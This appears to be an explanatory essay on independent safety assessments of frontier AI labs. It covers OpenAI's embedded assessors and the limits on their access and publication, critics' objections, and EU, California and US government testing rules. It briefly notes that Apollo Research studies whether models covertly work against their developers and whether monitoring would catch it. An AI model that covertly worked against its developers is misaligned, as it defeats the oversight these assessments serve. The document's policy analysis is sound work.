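OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and now it also offered some of them training data, monitoring records, source code and conversations with its researchers. The assessors would publish their own reports, but OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays.

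The terms varied between assessors, and they were generally narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
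| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Approved employees, and others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redaction of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

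METR's assignment at OpenAI was also narrower, as it would look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR could set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also planned a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but had not yet agreed on its scope. Goodfire would study the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a technical partner than an auditor.

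thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule on conversations with employees. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a good reviewer would want confirmation anyway. But if the records are among the things OpenAI has withheld, the company can keep the claim out of the report by staying silent.

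Apollo secured some protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the final report will list each request and the answer. Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

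The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of an outside review. The public has no other way to learn about these models, since independent researchers can't test them and users haven't tried them. The committee will see the results, but the committee is part of the organisation under review. OpenAI may not want competitors to learn about its unreleased models. That would justify removing technical details, but hardly a ban on publishing any results.

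Critics mainly objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell reviewers what they are missing. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

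According to thezvi, the three dismissed researchers all thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones has an interest too, because its publisher is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of its complaints against the assessors' announcements.

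OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A first trial may reasonably start small, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But Altman had not promised a small trial, and the assessors cannot make him keep his promises.

### What governments require

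The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The company still chooses the evaluator. It can also decline to sign, as Meta said it would in 2025, and show compliance some other way.

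California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, since a commitment that it "may consider" outside testing is hard to violate.

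Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic describes the agreement as a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, so the company evidently believes that terms like theirs satisfy the agreement.

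The US government also tests models itself. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but within weeks the government showed that it could stop a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concludes that the voluntary framework works as a licensing system in practice.

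Outsiders know little about how the Trump administration's AI testing framework works. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A serious test of whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may contain classified knowledge. Testers also have to keep their questions from the companies, which was the purpose of AISI's trial with a secure enclave. If the government announced that a model had nearly failed a test of hacking ability, criminals would know which model to try.

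None of these reasons requires officials to hide who runs the tests, how many models they have examined, what kinds of danger they look for or what happens after a failure. The NSA's review of Skipjack was also classified, but the public at least knew the names of the five outsiders and what they had tried. Without such facts, the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had displeased them. It also can't tell whether a model on the market passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested.

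Officials can delay a release, so they are better placed than METR to act on a bad result, though METR is better placed to tell the public why the result was bad. A user of a new model in late 2026 can't see the government's tests or some of METR's most important evidence, and so has to trust the judgement of both. The user also has to trust that the company gave both reviewers the right model and accurate records.
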